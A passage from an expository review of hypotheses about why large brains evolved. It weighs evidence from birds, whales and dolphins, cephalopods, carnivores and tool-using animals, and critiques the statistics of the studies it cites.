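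Hooper's team then compared statistical models of the Corvides, the group of perching birds that includes crows, jays and shrikes. Using temperature variation from Fristoe's study, they found no link between environmental variation and brain size in 59 species. Using Sayol's two scales, they found a significant link in 46 species. Its significance depended on how they classified birds such as jackdaws, which migrate only in northern and eastern Europe. When they counted these partial migrants as residents, the p-values for the two scales rose from 0.03 and 0.04 to 0.055 and 0.07, just above the usual limit of 0.05.

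In that last comparison, the conclusion changed even though the estimated effects hardly did, so the evidence was about equally strong before and after. A few dozen species are therefore too few to settle the question. Sayol's main result is less vulnerable because it comes from a much larger sample, a single method of measuring brains, and specimens of known body size. Random measurement errors are also more likely to hide a weak link than to create one.

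An average across species can also hide two opposite trends. In *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, Fristoe and Botero (2019) divided the world into six climate regions and compared the resident birds of each with 10,000 random samples from a pool of 1,280 species. In most regions, brain sizes formed an ordinary bell curve. The coldest and least predictable regions had more large-brained and more small-brained species than expected, and almost none in between. Migrants that breed in the same regions did not show this split, so Fristoe and Botero attribute it mainly to winter.

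Large-brained residents are the more common type. Many survive the winter by storing food, feeding in groups or switching between ways of foraging. Small-brained residents include grouse, which can live on buds, twigs and conifer needles. This food is easy to find even in snow, but digesting it takes a large gut that uses a lot of energy. Small-brained birds in these regions also tend to have large bodies, which retain heat and store fat well. They tend to produce many young too, so their numbers recover quickly after a hard winter.

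A variable climate therefore favours large brains in birds that eat rich food and breed slowly, while other species survive by being tough or prolific. However, the random samples treated each species as a separate observation. Grouse inherited many of these traits together, so the small-brained strategy may have evolved only a few times.

### Food shortage and parental care

Food shortages could also keep brains small. Van Schaik and colleagues point out that an animal cannot cut the energy supply to its brain when food runs out, and that an interruption can do lasting damage, especially during growth. Harsh seasons should therefore limit brain size unless the animal can keep its energy intake steady. The buffer hypothesis instead predicts larger brains in seasonal places. Both effects could operate at once, in which case the correlation across species would show only their net effect.

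The energy problem is worst for the young, because a brain needs energy long before it can help a bird find food. Crows, parrots and owls hatch helpless, and their parents feed them until their brains have finished growing. Ducklings and grouse chicks leave the nest within a day or two and find their own food. Species whose chicks feed themselves have smaller adult brains for their body size. This is another possible reason for the small brains of grouse, unrelated to winter or conifer needles.

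The Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior's *Clever birds need caring parents* (2023) reports that Michael Griesser, van Schaik and colleagues tested this idea on 1,176 species. They measured parental provisioning by egg size, clutch size, the number of carers, how helpless the chicks are at hatching and how long the parents feed them. These measures accounted for about 50 per cent of the variation in relative brain size, while a second model, based on diet, foraging, climate, movement and social life, accounted for 38 per cent. Combining the two raised the figure to only 57 per cent. In the second model, species with lasting pair bonds had somewhat larger brains, but that effect disappeared once the researchers included parental provisioning.

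In *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates*, Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025) found that, among 1,136 bird species, those with larger hatchlings tend to have larger adult brains. They estimate that if two species have the same adult body mass but one has hatchlings twice as heavy, that species has a brain about 27 per cent larger. In *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds*, Hardie and Cooney (2022) found strong effects of both development and foraging niche in 1,886 species. They interpret the effect of foraging niche as selection for complex motor skills. The effects of social bonds and territoriality contradicted the predictions of the social brain hypothesis.

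The provisioning results are impressive, but they may rest on fewer independent cases than they appear to. Birds have seldom switched between helpless and independent chicks, so much of the evidence comes from a few old branches of the family tree. Cause and effect may also run both ways, because more intelligent parents may be better at feeding their young. Most importantly, parental feeding explains how a chick gets enough energy to grow a large brain, but not what the brain is for. Van Schaik and colleagues accept this and treat the two kinds of explanation as complementary.

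The combination could explain why seasonal regions have so many large-brained birds despite winter food shortages. Most birds there breed in spring and summer, when food is plentiful, and in species with helpless chicks the brain is fully grown by the time the young leave the nest. Winter shortages would then affect the brain's upkeep more than its growth.

### Whether large brains came before the move

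The correlation between large brains and variable climates could have arisen in two ways. Birds may have moved into seasonal regions and then evolved larger brains, or birds that already had large brains may have been the ones able to settle there. Buffering would be useful in both cases, but it would explain the original increase in brain size only in the first.

Sayol's team tried to separate these possibilities by reconstructing when lineages moved between tropical and temperate regions. They used models with an optimum brain size, as Grabowski's team later did for primates, and let the optimum depend on where the birds lived and whether they migrated. A model with separate optima fitted better than random drift, and the optimum was larger for temperate residents than for tropical birds. This would be expected if brains grew after the move. However, the method starts from the reconstructed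 moves and does not test whether brain size made a move more likely. If only large-brained lineages managed to settle in temperate regions, the optimum there could also appear larger. Sayol and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot rule this out.

Fristoe, Iwaniuk and Botero examined the order of events directly and reached a different conclusion. According to *Which came first*, a news article from Washington University in St. Louis, they found that large brains were no more likely to evolve in variable habitats than in stable ones. But large-brained birds were better at colonising seasonal and unpredictable places, so in many cases the large brain came first. The introduction studies make this plausible, since they show large-brained birds doing better in unfamiliar places within historical times.

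Parental care may have changed even earlier. According to Szymon Drobniak, who co-authored Griesser's study and is quoted by Jagiellonian University, bird brains started to change in size only after a major evolutionary change in parental care. Researchers infer all these sequences from living species and cannot observe where an extinct ancestor lived or how it fed its young. Still, the available evidence better supports buffering as a reason birds kept large brains, and spread into seasonal regions with them, than as the reason the brains first grew.

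Keeping a large brain also requires an explanation. As Sayol and colleagues argue, an organ that uses so much energy would probably shrink in a harsh climate if it brought no benefit there. Selection could also have enlarged the brain further after a lineage moved into such a climate, so buffering may explain some of the growth even in lineages that arrived with large brains. Crows and ravens could be an example. They belong to the Corvides, which originated about 30 million years ago on tropical islands in the region of present-day New Guinea and have since spread to every continent except Antarctica. Buffering may have helped crows and ravens live through northern winters, but something else may have started the growth of their brains.

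## Whales and dolphins: brain size, group life and culture

Cetaceans (whales, dolphins and porpoises) are a strong test of the proposed selection pressures because their large brains evolved under very different conditions from those of apes and crows. Their ancestors, land mammals related to hippopotamuses and cattle, took to the water about 50 million years ago. Cetaceans have no hands, so they can do little with objects except push them or carry them in the mouth. They eat swimming or drifting prey, not fruit. A pressure that explains large brains in both primates and cetaceans therefore cannot depend on handling objects with fingers or finding fruit.

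The sperm whale has the heaviest brain of any animal, about 60 per cent heavier than an elephant's (Marino, Connor and colleagues, 2007, *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition*). An adult killer whale's brain weighs over 6 kg, and a bottlenose dolphin's is slightly heavier than a human's. Some dolphin species have an encephalization quotient above 4, second only to humans. The long-finned pilot whale's is 2.4, about the same as a chimpanzee's. Baleen whales, which filter their food from the water, generally have much smaller brains relative to their bodies than toothed whales do.

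### The dispute over neuron counts

Published estimates of the number of neurons in a large dolphin's cortex differ about tenfold. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, used stereology to estimate the number in ten long-finned pilot whales from a hunt in the Faroe Islands. They counted neurons in small frames placed on thin slices of tissue, then multiplied the average density by the volume of the neocortex. The whales averaged 37.2 billion neurons, almost twice the human number by the same method.

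The killer whale's total may be higher still. Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues (2019), in *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums may limit*, found an average of 16,270 neurons per cubic millimetre at four sites in the cortex of a 6,215 g brain. Grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the cortex's neurons, made up 44 per cent of the brain's mass, or about 2,640 cubic centimetres. Multiplying this volume by the average density gives roughly 43 billion neurons.

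Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, reject such totals. They used the isotropic fractionator, which turns brain tissue into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei so that a small sample represents the whole. They divided the right half of a minke whale's cortex into 148 blocks, counted the neurons in each and doubled the result. This gave 3.2 billion neurons, whereas an earlier stereological study of the species reported 12.8 billion. Using the relationship between brain mass and neuron number in hoofed mammals, they predict 4.7 billion cortical neurons for a killer whale and 3 billion for a short-finned pilot whale, compared with 6 to 7 billion in chimpanzees.

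Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues attribute the higher figures to undersampling. The earlier minke study counted at most 215 neurons per brain, probably fewer than one per frame. Mortensen's team counted an average of 198 per whale, so each counted neuron represented nearly 190 million in the estimate. But a small random sample usually makes estimates vary widely rather than run ten times too high, and the estimates for the ten pilot whales all fell between 29 and 46 billion neurons. Undersampling may not be the whole explanation.

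They also criticise Ridgway and colleagues for giving every layer of the cortex equal weight in their average, although the outermost layer is thick and has very few neurons. This objection is correct but explains only a small part of the gap. If that layer made up a third of the killer whale's cortex and the other five layers shared the rest equally, the estimate would fall from 43 billion neurons to about 35 billion.

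The low predictions for dolphins are also weakly supported, because they extend a rule for hoofed mammals to toothed whales on evidence from one baleen whale. Ridgway's team found a higher neuron density in the killer whale than in a Cuvier's beaked whale, whose brain was only a third as heavy. A single rule based on brain mass predicts a lower density in the heavier brain. The dispute will probably continue until someone applies the newer method to a dolphin. Until then, killer whales could rank either below chimpanzees or above humans in neuron number.

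### Group size, diet and diving

*The social and cultural roots of whale and dolphin brains* (Fox, Muthukrishna and Shultz, 2017) reports the main test of the social brain hypothesis in cetaceans. Its database covers 90 species, 46 of which had enough data to compare brain size with social life. Muthukrishna had also helped develop the cultural brain model, which predicts that large brains, group life and a wide range of learned behaviour will evolve together.

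Brain size did not rise or fall steadily with group size. Fox and colleagues therefore added the square of group size to their phylogenetic regression:

log(brain) = a + b₁ log(body) + b₂ log(group) + b₃ [log(group)]²

If b₂ is positive and b₃ is negative, expected brain size rises with group size up to a point and then falls. The data fitted this curve well, with the largest brains at medium group sizes. The exact peak is uncertain because the published estimate of b₂ lies outside its confidence interval, which suggests a misprint.

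The team also had a computer sort species into three classes, using only average group size. Species in the first class usually live alone or in temporary gatherings, those in the second form mid-sized groups, and those in the third form "mega-pods" of dozens to hundreds. Species in mid-sized groups had brains about 35 per cent larger for their body size than species in the first class, although the margin of error just included no difference. Fox and colleagues attribute the pattern to strong, lasting bonds, which they consider typical of mid-sized groups. However, the regression did not test the strength of these bonds because the classes were based on group size alone.

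Their other measure of social life was a social repertoire score. They searched the literature for eight kinds of behaviour:

- alliances
- care of companions or of others' young
- cooperation with other species
- group hunting
- joint defence against predators
- social play
- social learning
- complex vocalisations

All the behaviours except joint defence varied together closely enough for the researchers to combine them into one score. They corrected the score for the number of publications on each species, since people have watched bottlenose dolphins far more than most beaked whales. Species with larger brains for their body size had higher scores.

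The same species also ate more kinds of prey and tended to live across a wider range of latitudes. Fox and colleagues measured diet on a four-point scale that counted all fish as one category, so they could easily have underestimated the importance of diet. The social score includes group hunting, which is also a way of getting food. The biologist Robert Barton told Scientific American that researchers should also examine brain regions separately, because the regions may evolve differently.

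*Co‐evolution of cerebral and cerebellar expansion in cetaceans* (2019) does this for the cerebrum, which includes the cortex, and the cerebellum. It reports no simple linear link between the size of either region and group size or social repertoire, but some evidence of a link with diet breadth. A linear test could miss a peak at mid-sized groups. But the link between brain size and social repertoire was linear, so the lack of one for either region weakens the social explanation more than the lack of a link with group size does.

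Diving may also account for part of Fox's pattern. Neurons use a lot of oxygen, and a whale has to make one breath last for the whole dive. Killer whales and Cuvier's beaked whales are similar in size, but the killer whale's brain is three times as heavy. Its longest dives last just over ten minutes, while the beaked whale's last more than two hours. Ridgway's team found a similar contrast between bottlenose dolphins and pygmy sperm whales. In both pairs, the species that dives longer is also more solitary. Small brains in solitary species could therefore be an adaptation to long dives, and Fox's analysis did not include dive time.

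The cognitive buffer hypothesis fits cetaceans poorly. It predicts that large-brained species live longer, as they do in birds, but Groot, Constantine and colleagues (2023), in *Phylogenetically controlled life history trait meta-analysis in cetaceans*, found the opposite. Basava and colleagues contrast this with positive results in other mammals, birds and amphibians. One possible reason is that a large adult whale has few predators and can live for months on its blubber, so flexible behaviour may save fewer lives than it does among small birds. The finding removes one of the hypothesis's main supports in cetaceans, though it does not rule out buffering in the ancestors of today's whales.

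### Evidence of culture at sea

Biologists can seldom run learning experiments on wild whales, so they infer culture from how behaviour spreads. The best-documented case is lobtail feeding among humpback whales in the Gulf of Maine. Humpbacks there trap fish by blowing a ring of bubbles around them, and in the early 1980s observers saw one whale slap the water with its tail before blowing the bubbles. Sierra Club's *Whales Like Us* recounts how this technique spread to hundreds of whales over three decades.

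Jenny Allen and colleagues showed in 2013 that social learning was probably responsible. They used network-based diffusion analysis, a method that tests whether a behaviour spreads along social ties. For a whale that does not yet use the technique, the rate of acquiring it is:

rateᵢ = λ₀ × (1 + s × Σ aᵢⱼzⱼ)

Here λ₀ is the rate of discovering the technique alone, and aᵢⱼ is how often whales i and j associate. The term zⱼ is 1 if whale j already uses the technique and 0 otherwise. The strength of social transmission is s, and if it is zero, companions have no effect on the rate. If s is 5, a whale with three companions that lobtail, each with an association of 0.2, will pick up the technique at four times the rate of a whale with no such companions.

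Allen's team fitted models with and without social transmission to 27 years of sightings. The models with it had at least a million times more support. Whales that feed in the same place meet often and find the same prey, so they can seem to be learning from each other even when they are not. The team therefore accounted for the abundance of sand lance, the small fish that lobtailing whales mostly catch. Sand lance abundance affected the spread of lobtail feeding, but social transmission was still needed to explain it. The method cannot distinguish copying from a milder influence, such as being drawn to places where others are feeding, and it provides no evidence of teaching.

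Humpback song changes even faster. Males in one population sing much the same song. In 1996, Michael Noad and colleagues heard two males off eastern Australia singing a song from the west coast, and by the end of 1997 nearly every male they recorded had switched to it. Ellen Garland and colleagues later tracked songs spreading east from Australia to French Polynesia. Genes cannot change this quickly, and the males switched songs as adults, so learning from other singers is the only plausible explanation.

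Inbal Arnon, Garland and colleagues reported in 2025 that humpback song shares a statistical pattern with human language. In eight years of recordings from New Caledonia, a few sound sequences were very common and most were rare, in roughly the proportions found among words. The researchers suggest that this pattern makes a long sequence easier to learn, but it does not show that the sound sequences have meanings.

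Some bottlenose dolphins in Shark Bay, Western Australia, wear a sea sponge on the beak while they search the seabed for buried fish. In 2005 Michael Krützen and colleagues found that almost all known sponge users belonged to one maternal line, and that no simple pattern of genetic inheritance explained the behaviour. Sonja Wild and colleagues later extended network-based diffusion analysis to compare the effects of social ties, genetic relatedness and habitat, and concluded that young dolphins learn sponging from their mothers. Another technique, chasing a fish into an empty shell and shaking it out at the surface, spread mainly between companions.

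Killer whales also hunt in different ways in different places. Some wash seals off ice floes with waves, and some slide onto beaches to seize them. In the north-eastern Pacific, one population eats fish and another eats marine mammals in the same waters. But the two have long been genetically distinct, so inherited differences may partly explain their diets. Beach hunting is better evidence of learning, because calves practise it for years alongside adults. Cetaceans can also make simple tools without hands. Michael Weiss and colleagues reported in 2025 that killer whales near the coast of Washington State break off lengths of kelp and roll them between their bodies, perhaps to groom each other.

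Female sperm whales live in small family units that belong to much larger clans. Members of a clan share a set of codas, which are short rhythmic patterns of clicks, and units associate almost entirely within their own clan even where several clans use the same waters. In 2022, Taylor Hersh and colleagues examined over 23,000 codas from the Pacific and found that the codas most typical of each clan differed more between clans whose ranges overlapped, as expected if these codas mark clan membership. In a 2025 study, Antonio Leitao and colleagues found that the fine timing of the remaining codas was more alike in overlapping clans, which they take as a sign that whales learn from other clans as well as their own.

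Gašper Beguš and colleagues argued in the same year that sperm whale clicks also vary in frequency, in ways that resemble human vowels. If the whales control this variation, codas carry more information than their rhythm alone. Showing that other whales respond to the variation would require playback experiments.

These records show that cetaceans learn from each other, but the cultural intelligence hypothesis also requires better learners to leave more offspring, and the evidence for that is thin. Janet Mann and colleagues found no clear difference in calving success between Shark Bay females that use sponges and those that do not. In killer whales, old females tend to lead their groups when salmon are scarce, so their knowledge may help relatives survive. Humpbacks pose a different problem for the hypothesis, because they maintain both song and feeding traditions with brains that are small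 for their body size. Such culture may require a brain of a certain absolute size, or it may not require an unusually enlarged brain at all.

### Heat production and echolocation

In 2006 the neuroscientist Paul Manger proposed that cetacean brains grew large to produce heat, and that cetaceans are less intelligent than many people think. Water can draw heat from a body about 90 times as fast as air at the same temperature. The main changes in cetacean brains came around the time the oceans cooled, some 20 million years after the animals' ancestors became fully aquatic. Manger also pointed to the brains' large number of glia, the cells that support neurons, as a possible source of heat.

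Marino and colleagues replied that behavioural, anatomical and fossil evidence all indicate that the brains evolved for complex cognition. They argue that a dolphin benefits from recognising companions, knowing their relationships and adjusting its behaviour to theirs. Fox and colleagues consider the heat hypothesis refuted and see the link between brain size and social repertoire as further evidence against it.

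Avelino-de-Souza, Manger and colleagues have since found some support for part of the idea. They looked for uncoupling proteins, which make cells release energy as heat. One of these proteins was present in all the cortical neurons they examined in the minke whale, but in only about 35 per cent of those in its hoofed relatives. Two others occurred in over half the glia of the minke whale's white matter. These findings suggest that whale brains can produce extra heat, although nobody has measured how much. They do not show that a need for heat made the brains larger, because the cells could have taken on this role after the brains were already large.

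Two other findings count against heat as the main cause. The minke whale has the ratio of glia to neurons expected of a mammal with its density of neurons, so the abundance of glia needs no special explanation. Cuvier's beaked whale spends much of its time in deep, cold water, yet its brain weighs a third as much as a killer whale's. It has more glia per neuron, which Ridgway's team thinks may help produce heat. If so, a whale can adapt to the cold by changing the mix of cells in its brain without enlarging it.

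Echolocation is another possible cause of large brains in toothed whales. These whales find prey by making clicks and listening for the echoes, and Harry Jerison suggested that processing this information required a large brain. In *Brain size evolution in whales and dolphins*, McCurry, Marx and colleagues list echolocation among the main candidates, with complex foraging and social life. It could help explain why toothed whales have larger brains for their bodies than baleen whales, which do not echolocate.

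Echolocation cannot explain the differences among toothed whales, because killer whales and beaked whales both echolocate, and many bats do so with tiny brains. In Mortensen's pilot whales, the primary auditory cortex contained only 2.3 billion of the 37.2 billion neurons, the same number as the primary visual cortex, although other areas also process sound. The timing is also doubtful, since *Co‐evolution of cerebral and cerebellar expansion in cetaceans* places major growth in both the cerebrum and cerebellum before echolocation evolved. If that reconstruction is right, echolocation may have contributed to later changes in toothed whale brains but did not start the enlargement.

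## Large brains without complex societies

Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish help separate the effects of social life from those of foraging, which usually occur together in primates, corvids and whales. They live alone or in schools of strangers. Most live less than two years and many die after breeding once, so the young grow up without parents to learn from. Yet their brains are about as large for their body size as those of some vertebrates. An octopus has up to 500 million neurons, although as many as 60 per cent are outside the brain, many in the arms.

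### Habitat and brain size in cephalopods

In one outcome of the cultural brain model, animals learn mostly by themselves, and their brain size depends on their surroundings rather than their companions. Basava and colleagues tested this on cephalopods. They searched 3,933 papers for 115 kinds of information on the 79 species with usable measurements of adult brains, about a tenth of living cephalopod species. They registered their predictions publicly, which made it harder to adjust them to the results.

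Their regressions estimated brain volume, including the optic lobes. They adjusted for shared descent, how much biologists had published on each species, and the length of the mantle, the main part of the body. The table gives effects in standard deviations of log brain volume. In the first and fourth rows, the effect is the difference between two groups of species. In the others, it is the change associated with an increase of one standard deviation in the predictor.

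| Feature | Effect on brain size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Seafloor instead of open water | 0.58 | 0.08 to 1.07 |
| Minimum recorded depth | −0.17 | −0.28 to −0.04 |
| Maximum recorded depth | −0.10 | −0.26 to 0.04 |
| Gregarious instead of solitary | −0.26 | −0.60 to 0.17 |
| Number of predator groups | 0.08 | −0.11 to 0.27 |
| Breadth of diet | 0.02 | −0.20 to 0.25 |
| Number of foraging behaviours | −0.06 | −0.30 to 0.18 |

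Species that live on or near the seafloor had larger brains than species of the open water, and so did species that occur in shallower water. Basava and colleagues describe the effect of seafloor versus open-water habitat as about two thirds as strong as that of body size. This comparison overstates the effect of habitat, because the figure for body size, 0.75, is the effect of one standard deviation, while the figure for habitat, 0.58, is the whole difference between the two groups. If half the species lived in each habitat, the effect of one standard deviation of habitat would be half that difference, or about 0.29.

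The estimate for social life rules out a strong positive effect but not a weak one. The comparison is also crude, because the gregarious cephalopods are schooling squid and cuttlefish with no lasting relationships to manage. Even a clear result would therefore be weak evidence about the kind of social life that Humphrey and Dunbar had in mind. Eleven species that tolerate company without schooling had somewhat larger brains than solitary ones (0.37, interval −0.02 to 0.79), but they are too few and too varied to interpret.

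The team had data on all 79 species only for habitat, depth and social life. The statistical model had to fill in diet values for nearly a third of the species. The team had planned to combine behaviours into one complexity score, but the behaviours did not vary together, and the better records on learning covered only seven or eight species. The theory predicts that larger-brained species have a wider range of behaviours, but the team found no sign of this. Missing data may be the reason, as the team suggests, but these data do not yet support the theory's central claim that cephalopods with larger brains learn more.

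Basava and colleagues state that they do not interpret their findings as causal, though they elsewhere call habitat a "likely selection pressure". Life on the seafloor may have favoured larger brains, larger-brained species may have been the ones able to live there, or some other trait may have evolved along with both. The researchers assume that shallow and seafloor habitats are richer in food and more complex, but measured neither directly. The extra energy and the harder problems occur together, as they do with fruit in primates. Muthukrishna was less guarded in a statement quoted in Nautilus' *How the Rule-Breaking Octopus Is Rewriting the Evolution of Intelligence*, saying that cephalopods reveal "another path to bigger brains".

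### Shell loss, predators and short lives

*Grow Smart and Die Young* (Amodio, Boeckle and colleagues, 2019) gives predators a larger role. In this account, the shell of some snail-like molluscs changed from armour into a buoyancy device about 530 million years ago. Arms and a centralised brain appeared at about the same time, perhaps because swimming and grasping required more coordination. Around 275 million years ago, the shell moved inside the body in the ancestors of squid and cuttlefish and disappeared in the ancestors of octopuses.

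Losing the outer shell opened up new habitats to cephalopods and exposed them to many more predators. Amodio and colleagues argue that both changes favoured intelligence. Food in the new habitats was hard to find and extract, and different predators required different responses. Young cuttlefish, for example, display false eyespots to predators that hunt by sight but flee immediately from those that hunt by smell.

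The same predators could explain the short lives. An animal that will probably be eaten soon does better to breed early than to save energy for later years. Nautiluses, which kept their outer shell, live for up to 20 years and breed several times. In the deep sea, where predators are scarce, one octopus broods its eggs for more than 50 months. Basava found that deep-living species have smaller brains, which fits an explanation based on predators as well as one based on food. The more direct test, which related brain size to the number of predator groups, gave only a weak positive estimate from patchy data.

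Sea slugs and their relatives are a problem for the account. Several of these groups also lost their shells and evolved short lives, but they defend themselves with poisons, camouflage or stinging cells, and never evolved large brains. Amodio's team suggests that cephalopods already had fairly complex brains when they lost the shell, which made further brain growth possible for them but not for slugs.

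In *Can Intelligence Gradually Evolve in a Shell?*, Mollo, Amodeo and Ghiselin (2019) argued that intelligence must have evolved before the shell was lost, because a soft animal with neither would have died out. Schnell, Ostojic and Fiorito replied in *Shell Loss in Cephalopods* that their own account never required intelligence to appear suddenly, and that a mollusc can lose its shell before it has another defence. Both accounts include some brain growth before the shell disappeared, so they are closer than the exchange suggests. If the shell shrank over many generations, each loss of protection could have favoured slightly more flexible behaviour. But if Mollo's team is right, predation on unprotected animals cannot explain how the intelligence began.

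### Which hypotheses cephalopods contradict

Cephalopods contradict any hypothesis that makes lasting relationships, skilled elders or a long life necessary for a large brain. These include the social and cultural intelligence hypotheses, when applied to all animals, and the usual form of the cognitive buffer hypothesis, in which the benefit of a large brain is extra breeding seasons. An animal that breeds only once cannot gain extra seasons, though flexible behaviour could still help it survive until it breeds. Basava's team also found slightly smaller brains in species that live across a wider range of latitudes, whereas those species should have larger brains if brains buffer animals against varied conditions.

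Octopus foraging is consistent with the ecological and technical hypotheses. Common octopuses in South Africa eat more than 35 species, and octopuses open clams and mussels by pulling the valves apart or by drilling through the shell and injecting a toxin. They also avoid places they have recently emptied of food. But Amodio and colleagues list the need to extract food as absent in cetaceans, so not every large-brained lineage shares it.

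Social competition also remains a possible selection pressure, in a narrower form. A small male cuttlefish can court a female with one side of his body while showing female colours to a rival male on the other. Cannibalism is widespread, so a mistake in courtship can be fatal. Some octopuses occupy neighbouring dens for long periods and meet often. Amodio's team therefore considers it too early to judge fully whether the social intelligence hypothesis applies to cephalopods.

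It is also uncertain how much of the convergent cognitive profile cephalopods share. Veined octopuses carry coconut shell halves and assemble them into a shelter when they need one, which looks like planning. But they may instead have learned to associate the shells with escaping an attack. When Amodio and colleagues wrote, nobody had run the controlled experiments needed to distinguish the two explanations. Cephalopods are therefore better evidence that large brains can evolve without complex societies than that the whole set of cognitive abilities can.

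### Dogs, bears and hyenas

Among mammals, the order Carnivora offers the clearest contrasts, because most of its species are solitary and a few live in packs, prides or clans. *Brain-size evolution and sociality in Carnivora* (Finarelli and Flynn, 2009) compared brain and body sizes across 289 living and extinct species and found that the link between sociality and larger brains depended entirely on the dog family. *Smart and social?* (2009), a release from the American Museum of Natural History, notes that bears and weasels also evolved large brains but are not social, while the small-brained hyenas and mongooses include both social and solitary species. *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* (Swanson, Holekamp and colleagues, 2012) found that land carnivores with more complex societies did not have larger brains for their body size.

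The dog family provides little more than one independent observation. Its members may have large brains because they live in packs, but other traits they share could be responsible.

The ecological results are only slightly more consistent. *Why big brains?* compared 85 carnivore species and found larger brains in those with larger home ranges, but no support for the social brain hypothesis. It also linked a broader diet to a smaller brain, the reverse of what Swanson's team had found. *The impact of environmental factors on the evolution of brain size* confirms the link with home range but reports smaller brains in species spread over a larger part of the world. That result, like the one in cephalopods, is hard to reconcile with the idea that large brains help species cope with varied conditions.

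Sarah Benson-Amram, Kay Holekamp and colleagues tested problem-solving in carnivores by giving 140 zoo animals from 39 species steel mesh boxes containing favourite foods. An animal had to slide a bolt to open the door, and 49 of the animals did so. Species with larger brains for their body size did better, a result that Loyant and colleagues cite in the continuing dispute over whether brain size predicts ability. Species that live in larger groups did no better. Nine of 13 bears opened the box, but none of the five mongooses did.

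This counts against Humphrey's claim that social life produced a general intelligence that animals can also use on practical problems. The box did not test social problems, so social carnivores may still be better at those. Brain size did not fully explain which animals succeeded, either. Animals of the dog family had about the same relative brain size as bears, on average, but only six of 25 opened the box. Bears' paws may have helped, since more dexterous animals tended to succeed, although that effect was not statistically significant. The team tested no more than nine animals of any species, so the results for single species are unreliable.

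Holekamp's long study of wild spotted hyenas in Kenya provides the best evidence that social life selects for intelligence. These hyenas live in large clans, inherit rank from their mothers and support one another in fights, much as baboons do. If this kind of social life selects for the same abilities in any lineage, hyenas should have evolved some of them independently of monkeys. *Big Cat Coalitions* reports that spotted hyenas have a relatively larger anterior cerebrum, the front part of the brain that contains most of the frontal cortex, than less social hyenas. Coatis, which are social, also have a relatively larger anterior cerebrum than less social members of the raccoon family. In another puzzle-box experiment, lions outperformed leopards and tigers.

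Swanson's team found a related pattern across carnivores, in which species with more complex societies had a larger cerebrum relative to the whole brain. Social life may therefore have changed the brain's proportions without enlarging it. But there are only four living species of hyena, and they also feed differently. Spotted hyenas hunt large prey, striped and brown hyenas mostly scavenge, and the aardwolf eats termites. Hunting could explain some of the difference in their brains.

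Skill at practical problems cannot settle whether intelligence depends on a complex society. *In what sense are dogs special?* describes spotted hyenas and meerkats as good at such problems, but the researchers who tested meerkats suspected that persistence mattered more than intelligence. Bears, which live mostly alone, have also used tools.

Mole-rats and reptiles also lack the expected link between social living and larger brains. Basava's review cites a study of African mole-rats in which solitary species had larger brains and more neurons than social ones. The study compared absolute brain size, so differences in body size may account for much of the gap. Among reptiles, solitary species had larger brains for their body size than social ones, and species in more complex habitats did not have larger brains. Reptiles are therefore an exception to both the social explanation and the ecological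 one, which cephalopods appear to support.

### What a counterexample can refute

Octopuses and bears are solitary but have large brains, and either lineage is enough to refute the claim that large brains always require a complex society. Neither refutes the weaker claim that complex societies tend to favour larger brains, since another pressure could have enlarged the brains of solitary animals. Social animals with small brains, such as spotted hyenas and naked mole-rats, are stronger evidence against the weaker claim, but they don't settle the question because the energy a larger brain uses may have prevented growth that social life favoured. In González-Forero's model, the same pressures enlarged the brain in some lineages and almost eliminated it in others.

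A relationship can hold on average despite exceptions. Basava and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of many studies, that found a positive relationship between social life and cognition, with no significant difference between primates and other animals. Most of the studies were on mammals and birds, so the average is weak evidence about cephalopods or reptiles. It does suggest that the social explanation's failures in carnivores should not be assumed to extend to all other animals.

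Defenders of the social hypothesis can restrict it to primates and a few other groups, but then fewer separate origins of large brains support it. Ecological explanations have the same limit, because the 79 cephalopod species inherited their large brains from common ancestors and so add perhaps one origin. The pressures that enlarged octopus brains also need not be the ones that enlarged chimpanzee brains.

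Restricting a hypothesis is more convincing when a theory specifies in advance where the effect should occur. The cultural brain model does this by predicting a link between brain size and group size mainly in animals that learn from each other. Cephalopods fit the model, but they were an easy test. Basava's team would have accepted a weak, absent or negative link between brain size and social life as consistent with the model, so only a clear positive link could have counted against it. A lineage that relies heavily on social learning but shows no link between brain size and group size would be a more serious challenge.

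## Tool use in crows, parrots and primates

The technical intelligence hypothesis can account for solitary animals such as octopuses and bears, because it attributes large brains to extracting food, handling objects and using tools rather than to social life. Tool use, the easiest of these behaviours to recognise, means using a loose object to act on something else, as a chimpanzee does when it pushes a stem into a termite mound. Yet several species that seldom or never use tools in the wild use them readily in captivity. It is therefore unclear whether tool use favoured the evolution of intelligence or whether animals that were already intelligent began using tools.

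### Tool users in the wild

Only a few lineages use tools regularly. According to Lefebvre's review, chimpanzees, orangutans and capuchin monkeys account for 96 per cent of the recorded cases in primates. They remain far above the primate average after a correction for how much researchers have studied each species. Capuchins are New World monkeys, only distantly related to apes. Most monkeys on both branches do not use tools, so the habit probably arose independently in capuchins and apes.

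In parts of central Africa, chimpanzees open a termite mound with a stout stick, then fish out the insects with a thinner, more flexible one. Some chimpanzee populations in West Africa crack nuts with stones. Bearded capuchins in Brazil crack palm nuts with stones of about a kilogram, often more than a quarter of the monkey's own weight. Archaeologists have dug up capuchin stone tools about 3,000 years old. On the coasts of Thailand and Myanmar, some long-tailed macaques open oysters and snails with stones. Schmitt and colleagues found that captive long-tailed macaques did worse than chimpanzees at tool use, so a species that does poorly in captive tests may still use tools in the wild.

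The New Caledonian crow, which lives on a remote Pacific island, is the best-studied tool-using bird. It uses a stick to poke a beetle larva in dead wood until the larva bites the stick, then pulls it out. According to *Hook innovation boosts foraging efficiency in tool-using crows* (2018), it is the only animal besides humans known to craft hooked tools in the wild. The crow snaps off a forked twig, holds it underfoot and carves the tip into a hook.

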